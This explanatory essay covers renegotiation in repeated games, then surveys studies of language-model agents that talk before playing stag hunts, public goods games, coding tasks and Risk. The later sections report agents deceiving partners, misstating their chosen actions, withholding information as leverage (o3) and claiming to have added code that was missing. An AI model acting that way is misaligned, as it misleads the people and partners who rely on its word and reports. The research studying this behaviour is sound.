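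Geir Asheim, whose work Farrell and Maskin describe, showed how the threat of being cheated can deter players from renegotiating. Suppose Artemis has cheated, and the plan calls for a punishment that hurts both players. If she proposes to cancel the punishment, Calliope can pretend to agree, cheat her, and then insist on returning to the original plan. That plan doesn't punish players who depart from it simultaneously, as both have done, so Artemis would do better to accept her punishment.

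Ray also questions the weak test that all of this builds on. Suppose Artemis and Calliope expect always to end up in one of two equilibria. One gives Artemis 1 and Calliope 2, and the other reverses those payoffs. This pair of equilibria passes the weak test because neither is better for both players. But if the players are patient, they could sustain something far better for both today by threatening to punish a cheater with the equilibrium she likes less. They would then have a reason to abandon the expectation that made the threat possible.

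### Cooperation that breaks down on schedule

In a game with a known last round, there is less room for disagreement about what players can propose. In the last round, they can agree only on an equilibrium of that round. In the round before, they can use only punishments they will still be willing to carry out in the last round, and so on back to the first. Ray uses a lender and a borrower to show that this restriction can make cooperation rise and fall in a regular cycle.

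In each round, the lender decides how much to lend and which of two projects the borrower must invest in. The lender earns the same interest on both, but the borrower earns more from the good project. The bad project can absorb only a limited amount of money. A borrower who defaults pays a fixed penalty.

For example, suppose the interest rate is 25 per cent and the penalty for default is 125. After interest, the borrower earns 50 per cent on the good project and 25 per cent on the bad one. The bad project can absorb at most 110. In the last round, the lender can safely lend 100, because a borrower who defaulted would keep the 125 owed but pay the same amount in penalty.

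In the second-to-last round, the lender can also threaten to put the last loan into the bad project if the borrower defaults, which would cost the borrower another 25. This makes a loan of 120 safe, because a borrower who defaulted would keep 150 but lose the same amount. The threat survives renegotiation because the lender earns the same interest on either project and has no reason to drop it.

One round earlier, this threat fails. The next loan will be 120, which is more than the bad project can take. Punishing a default would mean cutting that loan to 110 and losing interest, so the lender and borrower would both prefer to cancel the punishment. The lender can therefore lend only 100. In the round before that, the threat works again, because the next loan is only 100, which the bad project can take. Over six rounds, the loans are 120, 100, 120, 100, 120 and 100. If the bad project can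 take more money, the cycle can be longer.

In this example, the loan falls to 100 because both players know they will cooperate so well in the next round that neither will want to spoil it. Neither player cheats or misunderstands anything. Ray notes that such breakdowns can be the only outcome that survives renegotiation.

The example depends on there being only two projects and a lender who doesn't care which one the borrower uses. Farrell and Maskin cite a result by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna that in most finitely repeated games, the payoffs that survive renegotiation become efficient as the game gets longer. Datta compared long finite games with infinite ones and found that the surviving payoffs need not converge as rounds are added. If they do converge, the limit almost satisfies an internal test that Ray proposed for the infinite game.

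### When proposing a better deal is risky

The definitions so far assume that players will switch to a credible agreement if it is better for both. They don't specify who proposes the agreement or what happens if the other player refuses. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, make both part of the game. After each round, with some probability, a randomly chosen player can propose a new plan for all future rounds, which the other player accepts or refuses. If the other player accepts, they carry out the plan. This requirement rules out babbling equilibria.

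A bad equilibrium can survive in this model if refusing a proposal gives a player more than accepting it. Suppose Artemis and Calliope average only 0.5 each in the prisoner's dilemma above. Artemis could propose that they cooperate, for 2 each, but if Calliope refuses, they move to a continuation worth 2.5 to her and 0.1 to Artemis. Calliope would refuse, and Artemis would be worse off than if she had kept quiet. If the same rule applies to Calliope's proposals, neither will propose cooperating, even though they can communicate easily and know each other's payoffs.

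Safronov and Strulovici compare this to bribery. A bribe may benefit both the giver and the official, but the official may gain even more by exposing it. Their later paper on contestable norms adds the example of harmful traditions, where a critic may lose status or freedom while the tradition's defenders gain. If Artemis asks Calliope to ignore the norm just once, that request is another proposal, and the norm can reward Calliope for refusing it too.

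Such a norm can't protect every bad outcome. Artemis could offer Calliope the outcome Calliope likes best in the game, and no reward for refusing would beat it. If players can make proposals often, neither will settle for less than they would get by making such an offer. Neither can be held below their minimax payoff either. Safronov and Strulovici prove that, for patient players, the higher of these two payoffs is each player's minimum, and that any feasible outcome giving both players more than their minimums can survive. If one outcome is best for both players, it is the only one that survives.

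Applying this to three games from earlier sections gives very different results:

| Game | Each player's minimax payoff | Each player's limit with frequent proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt with payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Evening out, where one outing gives 2 and 1 and the other 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, Calliope can't get more than 9, so she has no reason to refuse when Artemis proposes hunting the stag. The hunters therefore always leave the bad equilibrium, as the optimists expect. But this assumes that they carry out whatever they accept, which Aumann doubted. For the couple, the limit of 1 is the same as Rabin found for long conversations before a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the freedom to propose changes doesn't help. Calliope's favourite outcome is to defect while Artemis cooperates, but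 proposing it would be pointless because it would give Artemis −1.

Proposals have less effect when players can make them less often. If the chance that someone can make a proposal after a given round is *q*(1 − δ), the couple's limit is at least

2/3 + (1/3) × (*q*/2)/(1 + *q*/2).

This is 2/3 when *q* is 0 and nobody can propose anything, 5/6 when *q* is 2, and close to 1 when *q* is large.

Penalizing proposals to renegotiate can protect useful punishments as well as bad outcomes. If Artemis cheats and then suggests skipping a long spell of mutual defection, the norm can call for punishing her for the suggestion and rewarding Calliope for refusing. The players can then use a punishment that hurts both of them, which Farrell and Maskin's weak test rules out. Safronov and Strulovici conclude that an agreement doesn't have to pass the weak test to survive renegotiation.

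A norm therefore includes rules about how to change its rules, and players could propose changing those rules too. In the 2018 paper, Safronov and Strulovici show that no list of proposals could include a response to every proposal on the list, so they describe proposals only by the payoffs that would follow. They also find that norms that are easier to change are more efficient but less stable. Some larger groups that decide by simple majority have no stable norm. Even two players may have no stable norm if they keep a fixed chance of making a proposal after every round, however short the rounds become.

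Safronov (2025), in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, describes a newer model, developed with Strulovici, that gives a much more precise prediction. Players return to efficient cooperation whenever they can renegotiate, and they renegotiate as often as they can without making cheating worthwhile. The shorter a price war is, the larger the share of the profit each firm needs to resist cheating. In the shortest workable war, these minimum shares add up to the whole profit, so the profit can be divided in only one way. Each firm's share is proportional to what it could gain by cheating, so a firm that could gain one and a half times as much as the other gets 60 per cent.

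This gives a larger share to players who have more to gain by cheating. A firm that cuts its production costs can gain more by undercutting its rival, so its share grows. But someone who becomes able to contribute to a joint project more easily has less to gain by shirking, so they end up with less. The prediction holds only for two players who don't randomize during punishments. It doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where players can punish cheating efficiently.

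### What happens when the players disagree

A norm that rewards Calliope for refusing a proposal has to depend on who proposed what and who turned it down. Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, rule this out by assuming that how players act after failing to agree does not depend on how the bargaining broke down. If Calliope refuses a good offer from Artemis, she can't expect a better continuation than if Artemis had never made it.

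Cheating can still have consequences, because it can change what the players would do if they failed to agree. An earlier version of the paper, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, assumes that the players can make payments to each other, choose the best available plan at the start of each period and split the gain. Suppose cooperation is worth 4 in total. If nobody has cheated, disagreement would leave the players with 1 each, so they gain 2 by agreeing, split it equally and end up with 2 each. If Artemis has cheated, disagreement would leave her with nothing and Calliope with 2. They still gain 2 by agreeing, but splitting that gain equally now leaves Artemis with 1 and Calliope with 3.

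Artemis loses a point by cheating, even though the players immediately renegotiate and never carry out the punishment, because the threat weakens the cheater's bargaining position. So renegotiation doesn't make threats useless, at least for players who bargain over a total they can divide freely.

Miller and Watson find that equilibria of this type exist for every discount factor and that they all produce the same total welfare. Even patient players may not achieve full efficiency, depending on the game and on how they bargain. Players generally have to do badly when they disagree in order to do as well as possible when they agree. An agent that could never act badly after a failed negotiation might therefore sustain less cooperation after a successful one.

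### Whether payments help

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) shows that payments between players can solve the existence problem that Farrell and Maskin found. In the paper's model, each player receives a fixed amount of money in every round and can give any part of it to the other. If the players have enough money and are patient enough, every two-player game with finitely many actions that meets some mild conditions has a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. All such equilibria are nearly efficient when the players are very patient.

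Fines alone aren't enough if players decide whether to pay at the same time as they choose their actions, as Baliga and Evans assume. If the players kept cooperating after every act of cheating and only fined the cheater, either player in the prisoner's dilemma could defect, refuse to pay, and get at least 3 in every round. Keeping both honest would therefore take at least 6 points a round, but cooperation produces only 4, so some punishments have to lower the players' combined payoff. In the agreements that work, the victim keeps the cheater's payoff low for a time and also collects a fine. The fine makes the victim so much better off that no other credible agreement is better for both.

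Baliga and Evans acknowledge that players facing a harsh punishment might reject it as unfair, even if doing so left them worse off. They also note that if players sometimes made mistakes, they might prefer a slightly less efficient agreement that never required punishment. Their result also leaves open how players would divide the gains, because any efficient split that gives both more than their minimax payoffs can be strongly renegotiation-proof.

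In Safronov and Strulovici's model, payments can keep players in a bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, hunting the stag together is best for both players, so without payments neither can gain by refusing a proposal to do it. With payments, the players can follow a norm under which whoever proposes the stag pays a fine to whoever refuses, and they can then remain stuck hunting hares. This can't happen in Baliga and Evans's model, which assumes that players will adopt any credible agreement they both prefer, so nobody can be fined for suggesting one. Whether payments help therefore depends on whether players can punish each other for making proposals.

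### What people do when they can talk again

Experiments on renegotiation have usually had two stages, like Ray's game with actions A, B and C. In that game, only the threat of a worse equilibrium in the second stage deters cheating in the first. If people renegotiate as the theory assumes, letting them talk between the stages should make cheating more common.

Ola Andersson and Erik Wengström found some support for this in *Credible communication and cooperation* (2012). In one version of their two-stage game, people could talk only before the first stage. In the other, they could also talk between the stages. Talking beforehand significantly increased cooperation only when people could not talk again. This suggests people took early promises and threats less seriously when they expected another conversation.

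Cooper and Kühn (2014) found, by contrast, that participants colluded more when they could chat again between the two stages of a game. The participants acted as firms that could undercut each other in the first stage and then played a coordination game in the second. Among the messages sent before the first stage, credible threats to punish cheating increased collusion the most, although promises to collude also helped. When participants had to choose from a limited set of messages, they didn't make credible threats, even though the set allowed them.

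In a second conversation, people can reproach a cheater as well as cancel a punishment. The cheater may find this unpleasant enough to behave better, and the victim may be too angry to accept a fresh start. Farrell and Maskin's theory includes neither possibility, though a victim who no longer trusts the cheater resembles the one in Rabin's model. The conflicting results leave open how often people forgive cheating when doing so would benefit both sides. Two-stage games also don't show whether people would keep up a long punishment, or whether they would replace one working agreement with another.

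### What makes an agreement unstable

An agreement that fails the strong test won't necessarily break down. Two firms that compete on price may keep to such an agreement for years. It is unstable only in the sense that after one firm cheats, the two can find another agreement that both prefer, and knowing this may tempt them to cheat.

For this to happen, every workable punishment must hurt both firms, and both must trust a new agreement. The problem disappears if the victim profits from the punishment, as in the penance plan, or if a large enough fine compensates the victim. It also disappears if the firms distrust new proposals or penalise each other for making them, but then they may be unable to leave a bad agreement. Agents that readily accept better proposals would escape more bad equilibria but depend more on punishments that don't hurt the punisher.

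## Language-model agents that talk before playing coordination games

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups ran similar experiments on language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose their messages and actions. The experimenters described the game in a prompt, asked each agent for a message, showed the messages to the other agents, and then asked each agent to act. Most of these experiments lasted several rounds, and the agents could see what had happened in earlier ones.

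### One word before the hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four agents play a stag hunt for three rounds. Each agent got 10 points if all four hunted stag, but if anyone hunted hare, the stag hunters got nothing. A hare hunter always got 3 points. Hunting stag is worthwhile if there is at least a 30 per cent chance that all three others will do it too. If the others decide independently, this requires each to be about 67 per cent likely to hunt stag.

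The agents in each group ran on four different models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Their cooperation rate rose from zero without talk to 96.7 per cent when each could broadcast a single word before choosing. In groups of two pairs of related models, talk raised the rate from 52.2 to 100 per cent. The agents soon settled on "stag", which made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds. Words like "together" worked less well, probably because they did not name an action.

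This was a pilot study, and the paper does not report how many groups took part. Another limitation is that the prompt for the message stage told agents to send something that would help them coordinate with the others, while the silent agents received no such instruction. That instruction alone may have encouraged stag hunting. Giving agents the same instruction but hiding their messages from each other would show how much of the effect came from reading them.

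### Talk compared with a curriculum

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach agents to cooperate through a series of progressively harder games. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a short strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts for the next game. The last game was a ten-round public goods game. In each round, four players received 20 tokens apiece and decided how many to put in a common pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6 and the players shared it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 of each token they put in. Players could then spend a token to take three away from another player.

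Agents that went through the full curriculum averaged 153.6 tokens, 27.4 per cent less than the 211.7 for untrained agents. Each condition had about 30 runs. The lessons seem to have caused the drop, because agents that played the same games but received bland advice averaged 251.1. The early games were short prisoner's dilemmas, and the lessons taught that cooperation collapses. One agent cited the lessons as its reason for defecting from the first round of the final game.

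The 96.7 per cent comes from the stag hunt and the 27.4 per cent from the public goods game, so comparing them does not show that talk works better than a curriculum. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested talk in the public goods game, where it raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered average payoffs by 31 per cent, from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

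Talk worked better when the pot was multiplied by four. Each player then gets back every token they contribute, so they lose nothing by contributing. In this version, talk raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent, and from zero to 100 per cent when the agents ran on the OpenAI models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. The paper presents the OpenAI result as confirmation on frontier models, but those models did not play the stag hunt, and they had nothing to lose by contributing.

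### When an agent misleads the others

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, used the same payoffs, one-word messages and four models, but replaced some of the agents with a script that always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. In computer science, "Byzantine" participants are ones that may fail in arbitrary or malicious ways. Each condition had 20 runs of five rounds.

Without a deceiver, all four agents hunted stag together in 77 per cent of rounds. With one, they never could, because a single hare hunter spoils the hunt. The other agents' choices are more informative. They chose stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second, after they had seen the deception, and 38 per cent in the last. With two deceivers, the other agents' share of stag choices fell from 100 to 23 per cent after one round.

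An agent that keeps hunting stag when the group includes a permanent hare hunter gives up 3 points a round and gains nothing in return. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare permanently after the first betrayal, and the two averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag and averaged 0.45. In the last round of one run, after four failures, Qwen reasoned that the repeated cooperative language might be a sign of growing trust.

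In another condition, the deceiver always said "stag" but hunted hare only half the time, at random. The group could then have succeeded in about half the rounds, but it succeeded in only 12 per cent. When the deceiver did hunt stag, most failures came from agents that no longer trusted the messages or each other.

The deceiver in these experiments gained nothing by lying, since hare yielded 3 whatever the others chose. The results therefore show how agents cope with a malicious or faulty participant rather than a self-interested one.

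In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such a collapse comes from lost trust. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in stag hunts where all the agents in a group ran on the same model. A successful stag hunter got 4, an unsuccessful one got nothing, and a hare hunter always got 2. The agents chose in turn, and the software secretly reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them. The reversed choices counted as those agents' actions, so what the others saw was not cheap talk.

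In groups of five agents that needed three to hunt stag, the software reversed up to four agents' choices. With four reversed, groups succeeded 12 per cent of the time, though their original choices would have succeeded 78 per cent of the time. The agents had become somewhat more cautious, but the reversals directly caused most of the failures.

### Who hears whom

El Mir and colleagues also varied which messages each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw the messages of its two neighbours. In a star, the central agent saw every message and the others saw only the central agent's. Only some groups knew about these limits. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag together when no deceiver was present.

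| | Everyone sees all messages | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents know who sees what** | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| **Agents do not know** | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Agents in a ring could coordinate perfectly while missing a quarter of the group's messages, as long as they didn't know that any were missing. El Mir and colleagues attribute the failures to agents speculating about what the unseen players intended. The payoffs did not force the agents to give up, because one that trusted both neighbours needed only 30 per cent confidence in the one player it could not hear.

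The prompts may have exaggerated this effect. Agents that knew about the limits also had instructions to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other agents' prompts left out the number of players and the past actions of any player whose messages they could not see. Even when everyone saw every message, the success rate was 70 per cent with the first kind of prompt and 100 per cent with the second, so the wording mattered. But wording alone does not explain the drop from 70 to 5 per cent in the ring, since agents in both conditions had the same instructions to think about safety.

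Adding a deceiver to the star made the other agents choose stag less often only when the deceiver was at the centre. They then chose stag 13 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in a star without a deceiver. When the deceiver was not at the centre, the figure was 28 per cent, about the same as without one.

El Mir and colleagues repeated the experiments with groups that included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found much the same pattern. In 12 of 27 runs with a deceiver, GPT-4o chose hare in the first round, before anyone had broken a promise.

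### Honest agents in a bad equilibrium

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models in groups of five. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing any earlier ones, and then acted. Each condition had 20 runs of ten rounds.

One of their games, Weakest Link, extends the stag hunt to several levels of effort. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own. If everyone chooses the same level, each gets that number of points, and no one can gain by changing alone. The game therefore has six such equilibria, which give each player from 0 to 5 points.

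| Model used by all five agents | Average payoff | Announcements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.44 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 15% |

The Claude agents announced and chose the highest effort in every round of every run. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 57 per cent of their announcements in the first round but no more than 19 per cent in any later round. Their average payoff still never rose above 0.80. No GPT-5.2 agent earned more than 3, so no group reached a common effort of 4 or 5. Once the agents mostly kept their word, they could have announced a higher effort and expected to be believed. The volunteers in Manchester also made believable announcements, and used them to settle on hare.

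Mixing the models showed that a good equilibrium can easily break down. The four Claude agents still averaged 4.82 when grouped with one GPT-5.2 agent that spoke last, but in groups with two GPT-5.2 agents, the three Claude agents averaged 0.62. The experiment had no condition without announcements, so it does not show whether talk helped any of these groups.

### Promises that agents do better to break

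The same models behaved differently when they could gain by breaking a promise. In the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But ordering the expensive dish adds 3.8 to a diner's own payoff whatever the others order, so an announcement of "cheap" is not self-committing.

GPT-5.2 agents ordered a different dish from the one they had announced 97 per cent of the time, and always ended up with 2 each. Claude agents all broke their announcements in the first round, but after that they mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and averaged 2.99, so a high rate of broken announcements does not always mean that agents are exploiting each other. In mixed groups, however, Llama's habits did them harm. A single Llama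 agent that spoke first among four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62.

A companion study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), tested nine models in one-round versions of the same games and found that they broke 56.6 per cent of their announcements. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, and many were not worth keeping. In Weakest Link, for example, an agent might learn that it had announced an effort of 5 while everyone else had announced 2. It would lose 4 points by keeping its word, but could gain 2 points by choosing 2, without hurting anyone. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how often agents break promises they have chosen to make.

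### Talking after something has gone wrong

Agents in a repeated game can also use talk to restore cooperation. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of Gemma 3 12B agents play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The software reversed each action with 10 per cent probability, so an agent could not tell whether the other had defected on purpose. The researchers ran 15 games with messages and 15 without for each pairing of agent types.

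In one game without messages, two agents kept retaliating for each other's last defection. One would return to cooperating just as the other retaliated, and eventually both defected until the end. In a game with messages, one agent announced that it would defect in that round but hoped both could cooperate afterwards, and both then cooperated. Across all the games without messages, agents with no special instructions had a 9 per cent chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection. Messages raised that chance to 22 per cent.

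These agents broke only about 1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, although the theory of renegotiation implies that easier forgiveness should make cheating more tempting. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84 per cent. In a simulation where more successful types of agent spread, the deceptive type died out when agents could send messages, because its partners could stop cooperating with it.

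Deception worked much better in a four-player game with a shared resource. A deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones averaged 7.13 points a round when the agents could exchange messages and 3.76 when they could not. The benevolent agents could not exclude it from the resource, so they could not stop helping it without also hurting each other.

### Why steadier play is not always better

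*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. It tested four small open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Pairs of agents running on the same model played ten rounds of a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma, a version of Chicken called Snowdrift, or Harmony, a game in which cooperating is always better. In half the pairs, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. The experiment presented each game in six ways, for example as a business or a team decision, and ran 100 pairs in every condition, for 19,200 pairs in all.

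Talk reduced the average rate of switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. It made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 comparisons and less steady in five. All five presented the game as a social or team situation.

Agents that rarely switch may still have settled on a bad outcome. In the stag hunt, two stag hunters got 5 each, two hare hunters got 1 each, and when one agent hunted stag and the other hare, the stag hunter got nothing and the hare hunter got 3. A pair that always hunts hare never switches and averages 1 each. A pair that alternates between hunting stag together and hunting hare together switches every round but averages 3 each. If talk led the second pair to hunt hare in every round, the drop in switching would look like a complete success, but it would reduce each agent's average payoff by two thirds.

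Lorè and colleagues found that talk increased the share of rounds in which both agents hunted stag from 55.9 to 82.5 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose from 42.2 to 72.3 per cent.

But the gains in the stag hunt came almost entirely from Qwen and Granite, which mostly alternated between stag and hare when silent, so they were not stuck hunting hare before they could talk. Of the Qwen agents, 88 per cent switched after every round. An agent that chose at random would switch at most half the time on average, so these agents were following a pattern. They alternated even in Harmony, where they had no strategic reason to, and Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last answer. Falcon and Gemma hunted stag about 87 and 91 per cent of the time without talk, and talk barely changed this.

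Some of the benefit may not depend on the messages' content. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues took Qwen's past decisions across all four games and changed only the latest message. Compared with no message, the partner's real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points. A few irrelevant facts, such as that the sky is blue, reduced it by 7.4 points. But when the same facts appeared to come from the partner, they increased switching by 8.2 points, so Qwen did respond to the apparent speaker.

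### Whether these games test Aumann's objection

Aumann's objection applies only when "stag" is not self-signalling. In most of these experiments, the payoffs give a player who chooses the safe action no motive to mislead the others. The table compares these payoffs with those in Aumann's game.

| Game | Payoff from the safe action | Can a player who chooses it gain by misleading others? | Confidence needed for the risky action |
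|---|---|---|---|
| Four-player stag hunt with one-word messages | Always 3 | No | 30% |
| Stag hunt with reversed choices | Always 2 | No | 50% |
| Weakest Link | Always 0 for no effort | No | 67% |
| Stag hunt with the four small models | 3 or 1 | Yes | 33% |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 8 or 7 | Yes | 87.5% |

For the games with more than two players, the last column gives the chance that enough of the others will take the risky action. In Weakest Link, each extra unit of effort costs 2 and earns 3 if everyone else matches it, so it is worthwhile if the chance that they will is at least two thirds.

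The success of one-word messages therefore doesn't test Aumann's objection. In the stag hunt that Lorè and colleagues used, a hare hunter does have a reason to lie, because a successful lie gains it 2 points. But both-stag is also risk-dominant in this game, so an agent could reasonably hunt stag even if it learned nothing from the message. The game also lasts ten rounds, so an agent caught lying might lose its partner's trust.

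Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, came closer to Aumann's argument in another way, by having agents choose an action before writing a message, the order in which Farrell accepted that Aumann was right. They tested 18 models, with free-text messages and 144 runs per condition. Every model misstated its choice in at least some conditions, generally more often when doing so could benefit it. Misstating a choice could not benefit a model in the stag hunt, because hare always yielded 10, whatever the other player chose.

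If this tendency carries over to Aumann's game, agents that plan to hunt hare will often announce "stag". None of these experiments shows whether other agents would believe them when an agent that hunts stag alone loses as much as it does in his game.

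## Whether more capable language-model agents coordinate better by talking

If capability gets agents to good outcomes, a stronger model should coordinate better than a weaker one on the same task. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, compared eight models using groups of ten agents that all ran on the same model. The ten agents held 100 pieces of information between them, and an agent needed four specific pieces to complete a task. Agents could request and send pieces for free, and senders kept their own copies, so helping others cost nothing. Each agent earned money only for tasks it completed itself but was told to maximise the whole group's revenue.

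A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table shows how many tasks five of the models completed, as a percentage of that total. The last two columns show results when software took over part of the exchange.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
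|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini. Across all eight models, general capability barely correlated with performance (r = 0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. All of them date from 2025, and newer models have surpassed them.

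When software answered its requests, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only answered them, it reached 15 per cent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information. In 39 per cent of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

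The results for o3-mini are harder to explain this way. It answered about 95 per cent of requests when agents did everything themselves, yet its groups completed only a third as many tasks when software made the requests. The extra requests may have been more than it could handle.

Paying senders a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information they sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Without this payment, the agents still gained nothing by withholding information, so they were not in a prisoner's dilemma and seem to have mistaken a shared task for a negotiation.

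*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) found that stronger models did better at cooperative games such as Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only limited hints. The best agents scored up to 21.9 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 17.5 for earlier systems based on language models. Players in these games share a single score, so they have no reason to mislead each other, and a player who interprets hints better helps everyone.

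### Agents that talked and still failed

Programmers who share a project also have a common goal, but they have much more to discuss. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same program. The features were compatible but usually affected the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. They succeeded only if their combined code passed the tests for both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since surpassed, succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

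The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. They made fewer conflicting edits than pairs that could not communicate, but were not significantly more successful. They tended to agree on which lines each would edit without settling what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts to find out what had gone wrong:

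| Cause | Failed attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs about the partner | 21 | An agent heard its partner's plan, then worked as if the partner's code would not exist |
| Promises not carried out | 16 | An agent promised to add a check and reported that it had, but the check was missing |
| Poor communication | 13 | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

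Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner their edits would clash if both added the same section. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and did so.

Neither agent could gain by breaking a promise, because both needed the combined program to work. Unlike the broken promises that worried Aumann, these were failures of skill. An agent may have lost track of what it had agreed to do, or wrongly believed it had done it. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes, because models learn to be wary of claims they cannot check. This helps them avoid misleading users but makes it hard for them to rely on a partner whose work they cannot see.

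Better models might make fewer of these mistakes, but a newer one did not close the gap between pairs and single agents. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 agents on 47 of the benchmark's tasks, of which a single agent solved 26 and a pair solved 13. They also excluded 183 of the 652 original tasks as broken, so the success rates in the first study are probably too low, but the gap remained on these 47 tasks, which were all valid.

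Pairs using Du and colleagues' system, Relic, solved 28 of the same tasks. Relic lets agents propose rules for working together, such as requiring a review whenever someone changes shared code, and uses software to enforce the rules the team adopts. It also changes how agents choose their next step, so the rules may not account for the whole improvement.

A separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra measured what enforcement adds. New teams passed 25 per cent of tests without inherited rules, 35 per cent when they could read an earlier team's rules, and 41 per cent when software also enforced them. Written rules therefore helped even without enforcement. The benefit of adding enforcement is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

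Teams sometimes do better than single agents. *TeamBench* (2026) compared agents working alone with teams whose members had separate roles. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of 13 models, solved 37.8 per cent of tasks as a team and 35.6 per cent alone. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points from teamwork, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B lost about five. Models that did badly alone tended to gain the most. Chance explains some of this, because a model that was unlucky when working alone would probably have done better on a second test anyway. Still, an agent that can do the whole job alone has less to gain from a partner, and misunderstandings between them can make the result worse.

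### Deals in a game with one winner

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that needed each other's help but could not all win, unlike coding partners, who succeed or fail together. The agents play a simplified version of the board game Risk, with four players and 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players can send troops to help each other and negotiate in private, exchanging up to eight messages at a time, but nothing forces them to keep a deal.

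Six models played, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers took 82 games in which a person faced three agents and compared them with agent-only games from the same starting positions.

| | People | Average of the six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
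| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations involving deception | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

Agents reached a deal in 94 per cent of their negotiations. People did so less often, though O'Neill and colleagues give the human rate as 73.5 per cent in some places in their paper and 83.5 per cent in another. People promised to send troops about once in every 16 deals, and the agents did so about six times as often.

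Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, kept more of its promises than the average agent but also misled its partners more often. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged deception by reading the agents' private explanations of their moves. An agent can keep a promise not to attack a neighbour while hiding that it wants the neighbour's land later, and a record of kept promises would not reveal this kind of deception.

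Grok 4.1 Fast played about as well as the human players when it used reasoning, and worse than them when it did not. But a stronger player in this game wins at the others' expense, so this result does not show that reasoning helps a group reach better outcomes.

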